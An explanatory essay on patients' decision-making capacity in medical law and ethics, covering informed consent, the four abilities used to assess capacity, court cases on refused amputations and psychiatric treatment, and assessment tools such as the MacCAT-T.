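# Decision-making capacity: how much competence a person needs to hold medical authority, with and without AI advice

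## What does it mean to have the capacity to decide?

Decision-making capacity, usually shortened to capacity, is the ability to make a particular medical decision for oneself at a particular time. In many Western countries, the law lets an adult who has capacity accept or refuse treatment against a doctor's advice. When an adult lacks it, someone else decides. The standard is modest enough that most adults meet it without knowing any medicine.

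In April 1978 Rosaria Candura, a 77-year-old widow with diabetes, had gangrene in her right foot and lower leg, and doctors at a hospital in Arlington, Massachusetts, advised her to have the leg amputated without delay. Surgeons had already amputated a toe and then part of the foot. Mrs Candura agreed to the operation but withdrew her consent that morning. In May she agreed again and changed her mind again. She told people that she had been unhappy since her husband died. She did not want to burden her children or live in a nursing home, she doubted that the operation would cure her, and she was not afraid of death. Her daughter asked a court for the power to consent in her place, and a judge granted it.

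In *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978), three judges of the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed that order. They accepted that Mrs Candura would very likely die soon without the operation, that she had a distorted sense of time and that her train of thought sometimes wandered. But they found no evidence that any of this stopped her from understanding that refusing the amputation meant choosing death. They contrasted her with a patient in Tennessee who wanted both to live and to avoid an amputation, and who did not see that the two were incompatible. Because Mrs Candura understood this, nobody could operate against her will. Why was the decision hers, when her surgeons knew far more than she did about gangrene and her chances?

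### Capacity and the other conditions of consent

Legally, she had capacity. That was enough because of informed consent, the doctrine that a doctor needs a patient's informed and voluntary agreement before treating her. The doctrine took hold in the second half of the twentieth century, in reaction to doctors and researchers who decided for people what was good for them. Once patients had the right to decide, somebody had to determine which patients could use it, and the modern concept of capacity grew out of that need.

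Many health professionals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, think of valid consent as a checklist of four conditions:

- The patient has capacity.
- The doctor has disclosed the relevant information.
- The patient has understood it.
- The patient chooses voluntarily.

In *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, the psychiatrist Appelbaum (2007) lists three requirements for informed consent: disclosure, a competent patient and a voluntary choice. Understanding doesn't need a separate entry because it is one of the abilities that make up capacity, along with appreciating one's situation, reasoning and expressing a choice. It can still be listed in both places if the ability to understand is distinguished from actual understanding. A patient may be able to understand her operation but not actually understand it because her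 surgeon never explained it.

Capacity differs from the other conditions because only a lack of capacity takes the decision away from the patient. If the surgeon has left out a serious risk, he should go back and mention it. If a son is bullying his mother into the operation, the staff should talk to her alone. In both situations the patient still decides. A mistake about capacity is serious in either direction because it either fails to protect a person who cannot decide or deprives a person who can decide of control over her own life.

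A patient with capacity has a very strong right to decide about her own treatment. In *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB*, Mr Justice Jackson (2014) called this right absolute in English law. The patient does not have to justify her decision to anyone, and a doctor who operates without her consent commits a criminal assault, however good his intentions. The right covers only the treatments her doctors are offering, so she cannot demand others.

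The terms "competence" and "capacity" are not used consistently. In the United States, many writers use "competence" for a judge's ruling and "capacity" for a clinician's opinion. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), an early and influential paper, treats competence as a legal concept that only a court can formally determine. In England and Wales, "capacity" is the legal term, set by the UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The distinction does not work well even in the United States. Appelbaum uses the two words interchangeably, on the grounds that neither doctors nor lawyers keep them separate, and adds that sending every doubtful case to a judge would probably bring both medicine and the courts to a halt. In practice, doctors decide whether a patient has capacity, and their decision stands unless someone challenges it in court.

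It is more useful to keep "capacity" for the yes-or-no status and "competence" for how good someone is at a task, which comes in degrees. American judges often write "competent" to mean that a person has capacity, as in Mrs Candura's case.

### The working assumptions

In *Ditching decision-making capacity*, Fogal and Schwan (2023) want to abandon the concept, but they clearly describe what they call the standard approach to it. That approach rests on a few assumptions that nearly everyone in hospitals and courts takes for granted.

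**The law presumes that adults have capacity.** In English law, anyone who claims that an adult lacks capacity has to show that this is more likely than not, and in Massachusetts the burden of proof fell on Mrs Candura's daughter. The presumption also appears in the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for American states, and in Utah's version of it, whose *Presumption of capacity* (2025) provision took effect on 1 January 2026.

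Assessors can easily reverse the presumption of capacity without noticing. The patient in the *Heart of England* case, known as JB, was a 62-year-old woman with schizophrenia and a gangrenous foot. One psychiatrist wrote that JB was "unable to clearly show" that she had considered the danger of refusing surgery. Another wrote that one needed to be certain of her capacity. Jackson found both remarks hard to reconcile with the burden of proof, since JB was presumed to have capacity and did not have to prove it.

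The opposite error is to use the presumption of capacity as an excuse not to assess it. A London council assessed a man's need for social care without checking his capacity, and a judge allowed it to rely on the presumption. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in 2026. According to *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the court held that whenever there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a qualified professional must assess it before the council finishes assessing the person's needs.

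**The standard for capacity must be one that most ordinary adults meet.** Appelbaum holds that only people at the very bottom of the performance curve should count as unable to decide. Jackson required JB to have only the broad, general understanding expected of the population at large, and noted that even her doctors would not claim to understand everything about her situation. He also did not treat dithering or avoiding the subject as signs of incapacity, because people with undoubted capacity do both when the options are bad. Test results are consistent with this standard, at least for healthy people. Fogal and Schwan cite a meta-analysis in which 2.8% of healthy elderly adults lacked capacity, compared with 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents.

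The standard for capacity is odd in that it starts from how many people should pass, rather than from what a good decision requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts disqualifying too many ordinary people as sufficient reason to reject a theory of capacity. Philosophical accounts of autonomy, or self-government, tend to disqualify too many people, and they are too abstract to guide a bedside assessment. So clinicians and lawyers built the concept of capacity largely without them, and it remains an open question whether a decision made with capacity is always an autonomous one.

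**Capacity belongs to one decision at one time.** Fogal and Schwan distinguish two reasons for this. Decisions differ in content, so a patient may be able to reason about when to go home and unable to reason about the overall goals of her care. Circumstances differ too: the same patient may follow an explanation in the morning and lose the thread in the evening, when she is tired or a drug has made her drowsy. (Whether the risk of a decision should also matter is much more contested.)

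JB's hospital argued that she lacked capacity to decide about treatment for her schizophrenia, and that this counted against her capacity to decide about her leg. Jackson did not accept the inference. A person can be wrong about whether she has a mental illness and still understand what an amputation is. Jackson also treated surgery on the limb as one decision, although JB's own representative suggested that the court need only consider the below-knee operation. The surgeons had wavered between cutting below, through and above the knee, and if each operation were a separate decision, every change of plan could require a new assessment.

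Because capacity varies in this way, other people can often improve it. The UK Parliament has barred anyone from treating a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. Appelbaum mentions ordinary steps such as treating a fever, reducing sedation and bringing in a friend whom a frightened patient trusts. He also recommends assessing the patient twice, at different times, where possible, before concluding that she cannot decide.

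**A capacity assessment ends in a yes or no.** The underlying abilities come in degrees, so the standard approach needs a threshold at or above which a person counts as having capacity. A hospital has to know who has the final say, and no one can partly have it. But a sharp threshold produces some arbitrary results near it. One clinical psychologist assessed JB in the morning and afternoon of the same day and came to opposite conclusions.

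**Neither unusual values nor a psychiatric diagnosis disqualifies a patient from deciding.** Some people refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons, and some patients on long-term dialysis would rather stop and die than continue. Most people would choose differently, but that is not evidence of a defect in these patients' thinking. A patient with a psychiatric illness can also have the capacity to decide. Jackson described a 1994 English case in which Mr C, a man with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital, believed he had had an international medical career and never lost a patient. He said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. The court found no proof that his illness prevented him from understanding the proposed amputation, and it upheld his refusal.

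**Capacity depends on how the patient decides.** If assessors could infer incapacity from a bad choice, the right to refuse treatment would protect only refusals they agreed with. So the usual test is whether the patient's beliefs and values are coherent, whether she can rank what matters to her, and whether her choice serves those priorities.

Culver and Gert object to this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. They imagine a severely depressed patient for whom only electroconvulsive therapy is likely to work. It has helped her before, but she is now so afraid of it that she would rather die. Her reasoning is consistent, given how much the fear matters to her, but Culver and Gert think her choice is irrational enough to override, judged by what most reasonable people would say. The case is hard, but their remedy still seems worse than the problem. Reasonable people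 disagree about how much suffering makes life not worth prolonging, so whether the dialysis patient could refuse treatment would depend on which view happened to prevail.

A process test can turn into an outcome test, depending on whom clinicians choose to assess. Nobody questioned Mrs Candura's competence until she withdrew her consent. In JB's case, a surgeon's colleagues doubted for months that she was able to refuse the operation, but once she agreed to it, the surgeon wrote of a "window of opportunity". If clinicians assess only patients who refuse treatment, a confused patient who agrees to it will go unnoticed.

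### What follows from a finding of incapacity

If the causes of a patient's incapacity cannot be corrected in time, someone else, called a surrogate, has to decide. The Uniform Law Commission recognises three kinds of surrogate: an agent whom the patient appointed in advance, a guardian authorised by a court, and a default surrogate, usually a relative, who decides when the patient has appointed no one. Many American states rank relatives, typically in the order spouse, adult children, parents and siblings. Patients may also have left written instructions. In an emergency, doctors can treat the patient on the assumption that a reasonable person would consent.

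English law gives relatives less power. The decision-maker must consult them where practicable, but they decide only if the patient has given them a power of attorney or a court has appointed them. Otherwise, a doctor who reasonably believes that the patient lacks capacity may give treatment that he reasonably believes is in her best interests. Anyone judging those interests must consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her if she had capacity.

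Such wishes can count against treatment even when the patient will die without it. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, Jackson (2015) had to decide whether doctors could amputate the foot of a 73-year-old man who would otherwise die within days or weeks. Mr B had a long-standing psychotic illness and heard the voices of angels. He thought his leg would recover if the staff let him use it, and he refused to discuss the options. Jackson spent over an hour with him in hospital before ruling. Partly on the basis of that conversation, he found that Mr B lacked capacity, but he still refused to authorise the operation.

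A finding of incapacity, in Jackson's words, is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights and freedoms. If a patient has capacity, her view is decisive and the question of her best interests does not arise. If she lacks it, her view is weighed along with everything else and does not automatically count for less. Mr B had opposed amputation for about a year. He was fiercely independent, his religious beliefs were part of who he was, and the best he could hope for after surgery was life in a nursing home, which he did not want.

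A 2026 ruling reached the opposite result. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Responding appropriately to the physical health needs* (2026) describes the case of CG, a 59-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia and a large pituitary tumour. He refused surgery because he was convinced that he had no tumour and needed new glasses. The judge authorised the operation and the use of restraint, and said that CG's lack of capacity should not leave him worse off than anyone else who needed the surgery.

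The two decisions are compatible because the medical prospects and the refusals were different. CG's refusal arose from a mistake about the facts, so the court could learn little from it about what he would want if he accepted that the tumour was there. Mr B was also mistaken about his leg, but he had told the judge, "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation." This view about how to live and die did not depend on his mistake.

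Another reason to listen to a patient who lacks capacity is that how well her life goes still depends in part on whether she gets what she cares about. Forced treatment may also fail if it needs her cooperation afterwards, and if she has a chronic illness, it can destroy the trust she will need the next time she falls ill.

### Being good at choosing and being entitled to choose

Fogal and Schwan's definition of decisional authority helps distinguish capacity from a low grade of medical expertise, which it could easily be mistaken for because capacity is a matter of ability. A patient has decisional authority over a choice if her decision will in fact settle which option prevails. A finding about capacity is supposed to answer the further question of who should have that authority.

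A patient who falls below a threshold of competence loses the authority to decide about her treatment, but competence above the threshold brings no more authority. A surgeon is better than most patients at predicting what an operation will do, and a level-headed daughter may be better than her mother at weighing that prediction, but neither skill gives them authority over the patient's decision. The judges in Mrs Candura's case asked only whether she could understand and appreciate what she was choosing, so evidence that her doctors or her daughter would have chosen better could not have changed the result.

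Showing why such a modest standard should outrank expertise requires a separate argument. But a surgeon's training gives her no authority over Mrs Candura's leg, and if she falls ill herself, she has the same authority over her own leg as Mrs Candura had over hers.

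## What must a patient be able to do?

Clinicians who assess capacity usually check whether the patient can express a choice, understand the relevant information, reason about it, and appreciate her situation. Appreciation means accepting that the medical facts apply to her and seeing what they mean for her life. It is the most disputed of the four abilities, and some laws leave it out.

### Where the four abilities came from

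In *Tests of competency to consent to treatment* (1977), Roth, Meisel and Lidz described five tests then in use. Depending on the test, a patient could count as competent if she had made a choice, if her choice was reasonable, if she had rational reasons for it, if she was able to understand what her doctor told her, or if she had actually understood it. People stressed different tests depending on how the question of competence had arisen.

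Appelbaum and Roth added appreciation to the list in 1982, in an article on consent to research. In 1988 Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out the four abilities in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, and developed them in a book ten years later. They left out the reasonable-choice test, which is based on what a patient decides rather than how.

Appelbaum and Grisso presented the four abilities as a description of what American law already required. In *Constructing Competence*, Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso (1996) later reviewed the cases and statutes and found all four abilities, but in different combinations. Courts and legislatures always required some understanding, and they required reasoning least often.

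Mary Northern, the Tennessee patient with whom the Massachusetts judges contrasted Mrs Candura, had some of these abilities but not others. In January 1978 she was 72 and in hospital in Nashville with gangrene in both feet, which her surgeons wanted to amputate. Her doctors put her chance of survival at about 50% with the operation and 5% to 10% without it. In *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978), the Tennessee Court of Appeals, two of whose judges had visited her in intensive care, described her as intelligent, lucid and articulate. Her feet were black, shrivelled and rotting, but she looked at them and would not accept that anything was wrong. A psychiatrist reported that she blamed the colour on soot or dirt and was certain that her feet would heal.

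Virginia Abernethy discussed what is almost certainly the same case in *Compassion, control, and decisions about competency* (1984), and the case has become a standard example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the woman has dementia and seems confused. She can repeat her surgeons' warning, but she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. The real Miss Northern was lucid, and her psychiatrist noted that she would not consider future plans.

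### Expressing a choice

The patient must reach a decision, communicate it somehow, and keep to it long enough for the staff to act on it. Appelbaum advises asking her whether she has decided to follow the doctor's recommendation, then asking again later to check that her answer is the same. A refusal such as "No, leave my leg alone" passes. She does not have to speak, and MDedge, a medical news site, gives eye blinks and handwriting as examples of acceptable answers. A patient in a coma fails, and so does one who reverses herself so often that nobody can carry out any treatment. Some wavering is acceptable, as with Mrs Candura, who agreed to her operation twice and withdrew twice.

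A patient who gives no answer may still be able to make a decision. Some stroke patients understand everything happening around them but cannot move even an eyelid. Other patients refuse to talk to the assessor. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* (2023), a survey of American state laws, reports that Appelbaum and Grisso thought it "clearly wrong" to treat such a refusal as incapacity. Yet many clinicians now cite Appelbaum and Grisso's model when they do this.

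Miss Northern passed, because she had made it plain that she did not want the amputation. The judges complained that she refused to make a choice, by which they meant that she would not say whether she preferred dying to losing her feet. When one of them asked her, she answered "possibly".

### Understanding

Berg and colleagues define understanding as the ability to comprehend what the doctor discloses. It does not include recognizing how the information applies to the patient's own situation. To assess understanding, the doctor explains the illness, the recommended treatment, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives, then asks the patient to repeat this in her own words.

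A patient facing an amputation would pass if she said that the infection in her foot was spreading, that the surgeons wanted to take her leg off below the knee, that she might die during the operation, and that she would probably die without it. She doesn't need to know how gangrene spreads. She would fail if, after several explanations, she still thought the surgeon was going to clean the wound and send her home.

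Some facts matter more than others, so counting a patient's correct answers is not enough. Berg and colleagues mention a heart patient who knows that a bypass operation should relieve her chest pain but not that it works by routing blood around a blockage. Technical gaps like this are common. But Berg and colleagues would not let a patient decide about surgery if she did not understand that a general anaesthetic would make her unconscious, however much else she remembered. They would probably also disqualify someone who volunteered for a medical experiment but could not tell it apart from ordinary treatment.

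A patient may get the facts wrong because the explanation was poor. *Clinical Issues in the Assessment of Competency* (1981) lists several things that can mislead an assessor, including inaccurate or incomplete disclosure, the setting of the conversation, and changes in the patient's mental state over time. So a clinician who hears a wrong answer should first explain the facts again in plainer language.

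In the textbook version of the gangrene case, the woman clearly understands, since she can repeat her surgeons' opinion. It is less clear whether Miss Northern did. Her surgeons wrote that she did not appear to understand that she would probably die without the amputation, and one judge doubted she had even registered that her doctors were telling her so. But she also disliked the subject and avoided it. A patient who cannot take in a warning is hard to distinguish from one who will not discuss it, and the judges never quite made the distinction, repeatedly describing her as "unable or unwilling" to recognise her condition.

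### Reasoning

Reasoning here means that the patient uses the information to compare her options in light of what she wants. The clinician asks how she reached her decision and what makes her chosen option better than the others. For research interviews, Berg and colleagues divided this ability into smaller tasks, such as asking for information, considering consequences, comparing two treatments and applying one's own preferences consistently.

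A patient who refuses an amputation because she "would sooner die at home with both legs than live in a nursing home with one" has given a good reason, even if the listener disagrees with her priorities. A patient would fail the test if she said she cared only about staying alive and agreed that the operation gave her the best chance, but refused it without being able to give any reason against it.

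A patient may give a poor answer only because she is bad at explaining herself. If she is frightened, she may say only "I just don't want it" until someone draws her out. An assessor who is checking whether she reasoned about her choice may also start judging whether the choice is reasonable. Berg and colleagues suspect that this risk is why some jurisdictions leave reasoning out. They reply that assessors can misuse any of the four abilities in this way, and that nobody has shown reasoning to be especially vulnerable. Still, they find the case for including reasoning weaker than the case for including appreciation.

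On their definition, a patient can reason well from a false belief. They imagine a man who refuses a medicine because he thinks it will make him microscopically small, which he does not want. His logic is sound, but Benjamin Freedman, an earlier writer on the subject, had also required the patient's premises to be acceptable.

Miss Northern's logic was sound in the same way. If her feet had been merely dirty and about to heal, letting anyone amputate them would have been absurd. She had expressed a choice, she may well have understood what her surgeons were saying, and her refusal followed from what she believed. Yet she did not want to die, and she was refusing the treatment that gave her the best chance of living.

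### Appreciation

A clinician can find out whether a patient understands by asking her what the doctor said. To find out whether she appreciates her situation, he has to ask what she herself thinks is wrong with her, whether she thinks she needs treatment, what she expects to happen without it, and why she thinks the doctor recommended it.

Mrs Candura passed because she believed that she had gangrene and would probably die of it, whereas Miss Northern failed because she did not believe this about herself. The Tennessee Court of Appeals required Miss Northern only to accept a few basic facts. It told her that it would respect her wishes if she said that she preferred death to losing her feet, however unreasonable other people might find that. Because she could not or would not accept the facts, the judges authorised a state official to consent for her, but only once both her surgeons had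 certified that her life depended on immediate amputation. The surgeons never operated, because complications had made surgery more dangerous. She died on 1 May 1978 when a clot from the dead tissue reached a vital organ.

A patient can understand a diagnosis without believing it, so a test of appreciation can identify people whom a test of understanding would miss. In research that Berg and colleagues describe, 24% of the patients with schizophrenia who did adequately on understanding scored in the impaired range on appreciation. This is not the proportion who lacked capacity, because the patients had recently entered hospital and the researchers set the cutoff for "impaired" arbitrarily.

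A patient can disagree with her doctor and still have capacity. She may accept that she hears voices and want them to stop, but reject the word "schizophrenia". Berg and colleagues treat a false belief as strong evidence of incapacity only when the patient holds it rigidly and it is a symptom of illness. The belief must also bear on the decision. Mr C's false belief that he had had a career in medicine did not bear on his.

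Their interviewers tested how rigid a patient's belief was. If a patient said that no drug could help him because he was too ill, the interviewer asked him to imagine a drug that had helped 90% of people who were just as ill, and asked whether it might be worth more than no treatment. If he said yes, he got credit for appreciation, because he had dropped his objection once the reason for it was gone.

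Abernethy thought the finding of incapacity in the gangrene case came too easily. Patients who hope to recover when their doctors expect them to die are not necessarily psychotic. She proposed that patients should keep the right to refuse treatment unless they were generally incompetent, meaning that they could not absorb information even on emotionally neutral subjects and could not make ordinary decisions unrelated to the crisis. Miss Northern, who had a good memory and talked intelligently about other things, would have kept her authority under that rule.

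The proposal would protect optimists and stop doctors from treating a refusal as proof of delusion. But it would also have left Miss Northern to die because of her belief about soot, when she had told everyone that she wanted to live. A person can be sensible about everything except the matter she has to decide. The better safeguard against Abernethy's worry is to be strict about what counts as denial. A patient who says "I know it looks bad, but I think I'll pull through" has accepted the facts and expects to beat the odds, whereas Miss Northern would not accept the evidence in front of her.

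### Must she be able to imagine the future?

So far, appreciation has meant only believing that the facts apply to oneself. In *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019) require slightly more. The patient must also connect the information with her own life, because the same diagnosis affects two people differently if their circumstances and attitudes to life differ. A stiff finger, for example, matters far more to a violinist than to most people.

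The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock go much further. They argue that a patient should be able to appreciate what it would be like to live with each possible outcome, and should consider this in deciding. The idea is attractive because a woman may accept that an amputation would put her in a wheelchair but have no idea what a day in one is like, even though that is a large part of what she is choosing.

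Few people are good at predicting their own feelings, a skill psychologists call affective forecasting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a long series of studies in which people did it badly. In one, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how they would feel if their university denied them a permanent post. They expected their unhappiness to last longer than it did for people who had been denied one.

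If capacity required accurate forecasts of this kind, most healthy adults would lack it, which is enough to rule out the demanding reading. It would also be unclear who should decide instead, since a daughter or surgeon trying to imagine the patient's life after the amputation is subject to the same errors. A patient's poor forecast is a good reason to let her talk to people who have had the operation, but not to take the decision away from her.

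These studies are compatible with a weaker requirement that the patient be able to picture an alternative at all. English judges sometimes rely on something like it. In *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021) analysed 131 judgments from England and Wales and identified 1,416 passages explaining why someone had or lacked capacity, 113 of which were about the ability to imagine or think abstractly. One concerned a woman who struggled to picture herself in a different setting. Someone who cannot conceive of living anywhere but her own home has a more basic difficulty than someone who misjudges how happy she would be elsewhere.

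### Delusion and religious belief

Suppose a Christian Scientist has gangrene in both feet and gets the same advice as Miss Northern. She can describe the state of her feet accurately, and she knows that her surgeons expect her to die without amputation. She refuses it because she believes that only prayer can heal her.

Taken literally, even the thin reading of appreciation might disqualify her, since she does not believe surgery would help. But most people who work with the four abilities would say she has capacity. Her belief comes from a religion that she shares with other people and held before she fell ill, whereas Miss Northern's psychiatrist thought that Miss Northern's belief about soot arose because her mind was shutting out something unbearable. Appreciation is therefore less a test of whether a patient's beliefs are true than of whether illness prevents her from taking in the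 evidence.

*The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* questions whether the four abilities can support this distinction. It argues that they treat a patient who rejects medicine because of a psychotic delusion the same as one who has rejected it all her life. The bare definition does not separate the two, so an assessor has to look into the history of the belief, which is sometimes messy.

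Pavlo, Bursztajn and Gutheil (1987), in *Christian Science and Competence to Make Treatment Choices*, describe one such patient. Mr L., a 30-year-old man diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia, refused medication in a Massachusetts hospital, saying he was a Christian Scientist. The church had rejected his application for membership. He believed he belonged to it because, during a previous hospital stay, he had opened his eyes after praying to his mother and seen the Christian Science chaplain. Earlier, when the FBI turned him down for a job, he had come to believe that he was an FBI agent.

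The staff saw the same pattern in both episodes and applied for a guardian, who consented to medication. Two weeks later Mr L. called the guardianship useful, and during the therapy that followed he wrote that he now considered Christian Science a "delusionary religion". Pavlo and colleagues admit that a patient's thanks may be mere compliance. He converted in the middle of a psychotic episode, and in a way that fitted his earlier delusions, which is stronger evidence that the staff were right.

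A patient can also hold both a delusion and a religious belief. In a 1987 Ohio case that Berg and colleagues discuss, a woman with uterine cancer refused treatment because she trusted in faith healing. She also had the delusion that an evangelist who claimed to be a faith healer was her husband. The court found that her faith in healing did not depend on this delusion. Since she accepted that she was ill and would probably die without treatment, she could refuse it. Berg and colleagues observe that courts find it hard to separate delusions from religious beliefs and tend to err on the side of religion.

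### How different laws test for capacity

Legislatures and courts have not all adopted the four abilities, and the differences are largest over appreciation.

In Mr C's case, *Re C* (1994), the English judge used a three-part test. The patient had to be able to take in and retain the information about his treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. Belief corresponds to appreciation on the thin reading. According to University Hospital Southampton, a surgeon had put C's chance of surviving without an amputation at 15%. The judge was satisfied that C believed what the doctors had told him "in his own way", which suggests that the judge did not expect C to agree with them in every respect.

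Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. The test does not include the word "believe". A Christian Scientist with no impairment of the mind or brain therefore cannot lack capacity under the Act, however strange her doctors find her reasons.

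The drafters also left out the word "appreciation" because they expected it to cause complications, but judges have used the idea. Kane and colleagues found that it was the most common explanation in the judgments, whatever the person's diagnosis, appearing in about 600 of the 1,416 passages. One of these concerned a patient who thought that "screen things" had put a tumour in her body to influence her doctors. Because the Act has no heading for appreciation, judges put it under the others. It made up 42% of the explanations linked to "understand" and 45% of those linked to "use or weigh". English law therefore requires appreciation in practice, and a clinician who went by the ordinary meaning of "understand" might not realise it.

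Ontario law explicitly requires a person to be able to understand the relevant information and to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision or of failing to make one. The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted this requirement in *Starson v Swayze* (2003). Starson, who had an engineering degree and a passion for physics, had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. He acknowledged that he had mental health problems and was not "normal", but he would not call his condition an illness. He refused medication because he feared that it would diminish his thinking. Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board had decided that he could not appreciate the consequences of leaving his illness untreated because he did not recognise that he was ill.

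The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Starson could refuse treatment. The majority held that a patient need not accept a diagnosis as long as he recognises how the condition affects him. They also thought that the Board had too little evidence and had let its view of what was best for Starson influence its finding, noting that it had written of its "great sadness" at what the disorder had done to his life. Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, argued that Starson might understand the illness in general terms but could not appreciate what treatment might do for him, because he could not see that he had the illness.

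The majority was right that a patient need not call his condition an illness to have capacity. He can know what his episodes are like and what the drugs do to his mind, and prefer the episodes, without using that word. The dissent is more persuasive about a patient who expects to stay well without medication because he cannot see that he has ever been unwell. He doesn't expect a decline, so he isn't accepting one in exchange for a clear head. Which of these descriptions fitted Starson was a question of fact, and the judges read the evidence differently.

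American law on capacity varies by state. Idaho was the first to define capacity for health care, in 1977, and most of the others did so in the 1990s or later, when doctors were already using the four abilities. By 2023, according to *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards*, 41 states and the District of Columbia had a definition. Ten of these 42 jurisdictions included three or four of the abilities, 23 included two, six included one and three included none. Thirty mentioned communicating a choice. Only South Carolina and Utah explicitly required rational or reasoned thinking, and three other states implied it with words such as "knowing" or "informed". The nine states without a definition left the matter to courts and doctors.

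These differences can decide who has authority over a patient's treatment. A woman with schizophrenia might be able to list the benefits and side effects of an antipsychotic drug but refuse it because she is sure nothing is wrong with her. In Massachusetts, she might well lose the right to decide. The state's highest court ruled in 1992 that a man in this position lacked capacity because, although he understood the risks of taking the drug, he did not appreciate the risks of refusing it. Alaska's statute also treated denying a disorder despite substantial evidence as a sign of incapacity.

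In 1994, Wisconsin's statute required a patient to express an understanding of a drug's advantages and disadvantages and of the alternatives. The state's Supreme Court held that a patient who could do this was competent to refuse the drug, and that her denial of any illness was irrelevant. The legislature has since added a provision under which a patient must also be able to apply that understanding to her own condition.

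## How is capacity tested, and how reliable are the tests?

Doctors often assess capacity informally. For example, a surgeon explains an operation, the patient asks how long she will be off her feet, and the surgeon concludes that she has understood. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) advises family doctors that a conversation like this is enough if the patient shows basic logic. Doctors should have a reason to doubt the patient's capacity before assessing it more formally.

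### Why a refusal attracts more attention than a yes

Barstow and colleagues give several reasons to assess a patient's capacity: a sudden change in mental state, incoherent conversation, refusal of a treatment that would obviously help, and quick agreement to a risky procedure that the patient has barely discussed.

In practice, refusals of treatment get most of the scrutiny. According to Physician's Weekly, clinicians typically evaluate patients who may lack capacity only when the decision is complex and risky or when the patient disagrees with them. When a patient agrees, the doctor can do what he already thinks best, so nobody at the bedside has a motive to question her capacity. If she refuses, he has to accept a bad outcome he could have prevented, unless she is found to lack capacity.

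This habit misses most of the people an assessment could protect. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, cite a finding that about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refuse treatment. From their own data, they estimate that at least 23% to 52% of inpatients with schizophrenia, and 5% to 24% of those with major depression, may have substantially impaired decision-making. Most of these patients must be agreeing to treatment. Missing them can do harm even if a surrogate would usually have agreed to the same treatment, because a surrogate would have asked about the alternatives, while a patient who agrees to everything will also agree to the wrong operation.

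MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, cite evidence that clinicians request capacity assessments disproportionately for patients from racial minorities. MacIntyre and colleagues also object to the risk factors that Barstow and colleagues tell doctors to watch for, which include little education, fear of hospitals and a language or cultural barrier, because they think such a list presents bias as if it were a fact about the patient. That criticism seems too harsh if the doctor responds to a language barrier by finding an interpreter, but it is fair if the doctor responds by expecting less of the patient.

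### From doubt to verdict

Barstow and colleagues recommend that the doctor first check for anything that might make a capable patient look incapable, such as deafness or the doctor's own use of jargon. They call this "pseudo-incapacity". The doctor should next look for causes of incapacity that treatment could reverse, such as an infection, low oxygen or the side effects of a drug. He should then consider whether the patient's values or culture explain a choice that puzzles him. He should interview her about the decision only after these checks, with prompts such as "Tell me what you really believe about your medical condition."

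One of their examples is an 88-year-old woman who lives alone and comes to hospital after a fall, with very low blood sodium. She has not renewed her heart medicines for more than six months. On the third day she feels better and wants to go home, although she cannot get out of bed without help. The staff recommend a rehabilitation unit, but she refuses. Barstow and colleagues think she probably lacks capacity, because she does not realise she will come to harm at home.

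They may be right, but their description isn't enough to settle it. Low sodium can cause confusion, so the staff should first make sure they have corrected it. Then somebody should ask her how she expects to get to the toilet. If she says she will manage as she always has, she has not taken in her condition. If she says her niece is moving in, she has a plan the staff can check. If she says she may well fall and die there, and prefers that to an institution, she appreciates her situation.

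If an interview doesn't settle whether a patient has capacity, the doctor can use a formal instrument or consult a colleague, often a psychiatrist. The treating doctor still makes the final decision. Barstow and colleagues advise the doctor to write down the patient's exact answers and, if still uncertain, to decide in the patient's favour.

### The MacCAT-T and the Aid to Capacity Evaluation

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, is an interview of about 15 to 20 minutes that Grisso and Appelbaum developed from longer research questionnaires. The assessor tells the patient about her illness and the proposed treatment, goes over anything she misunderstood, and questions her on each of the four abilities. The assessor scores each item 0, 1 or 2. The maximum scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

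Assessors do not add these four scores together, because a patient who understood every word but believed none of it could then make up the difference with high scores elsewhere. The separate scales have no pass mark either. Grisso and Appelbaum argue that no single number could work in every case, because how serious a deficit must be to establish incapacity depends on the illness, the treatments and their probable consequences, and because different jurisdictions count different abilities. The assessor must therefore use the scores as evidence and judge whether the patient has capacity. This is more honest than inventing a cutoff, but two assessors can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the patient should make the decision.

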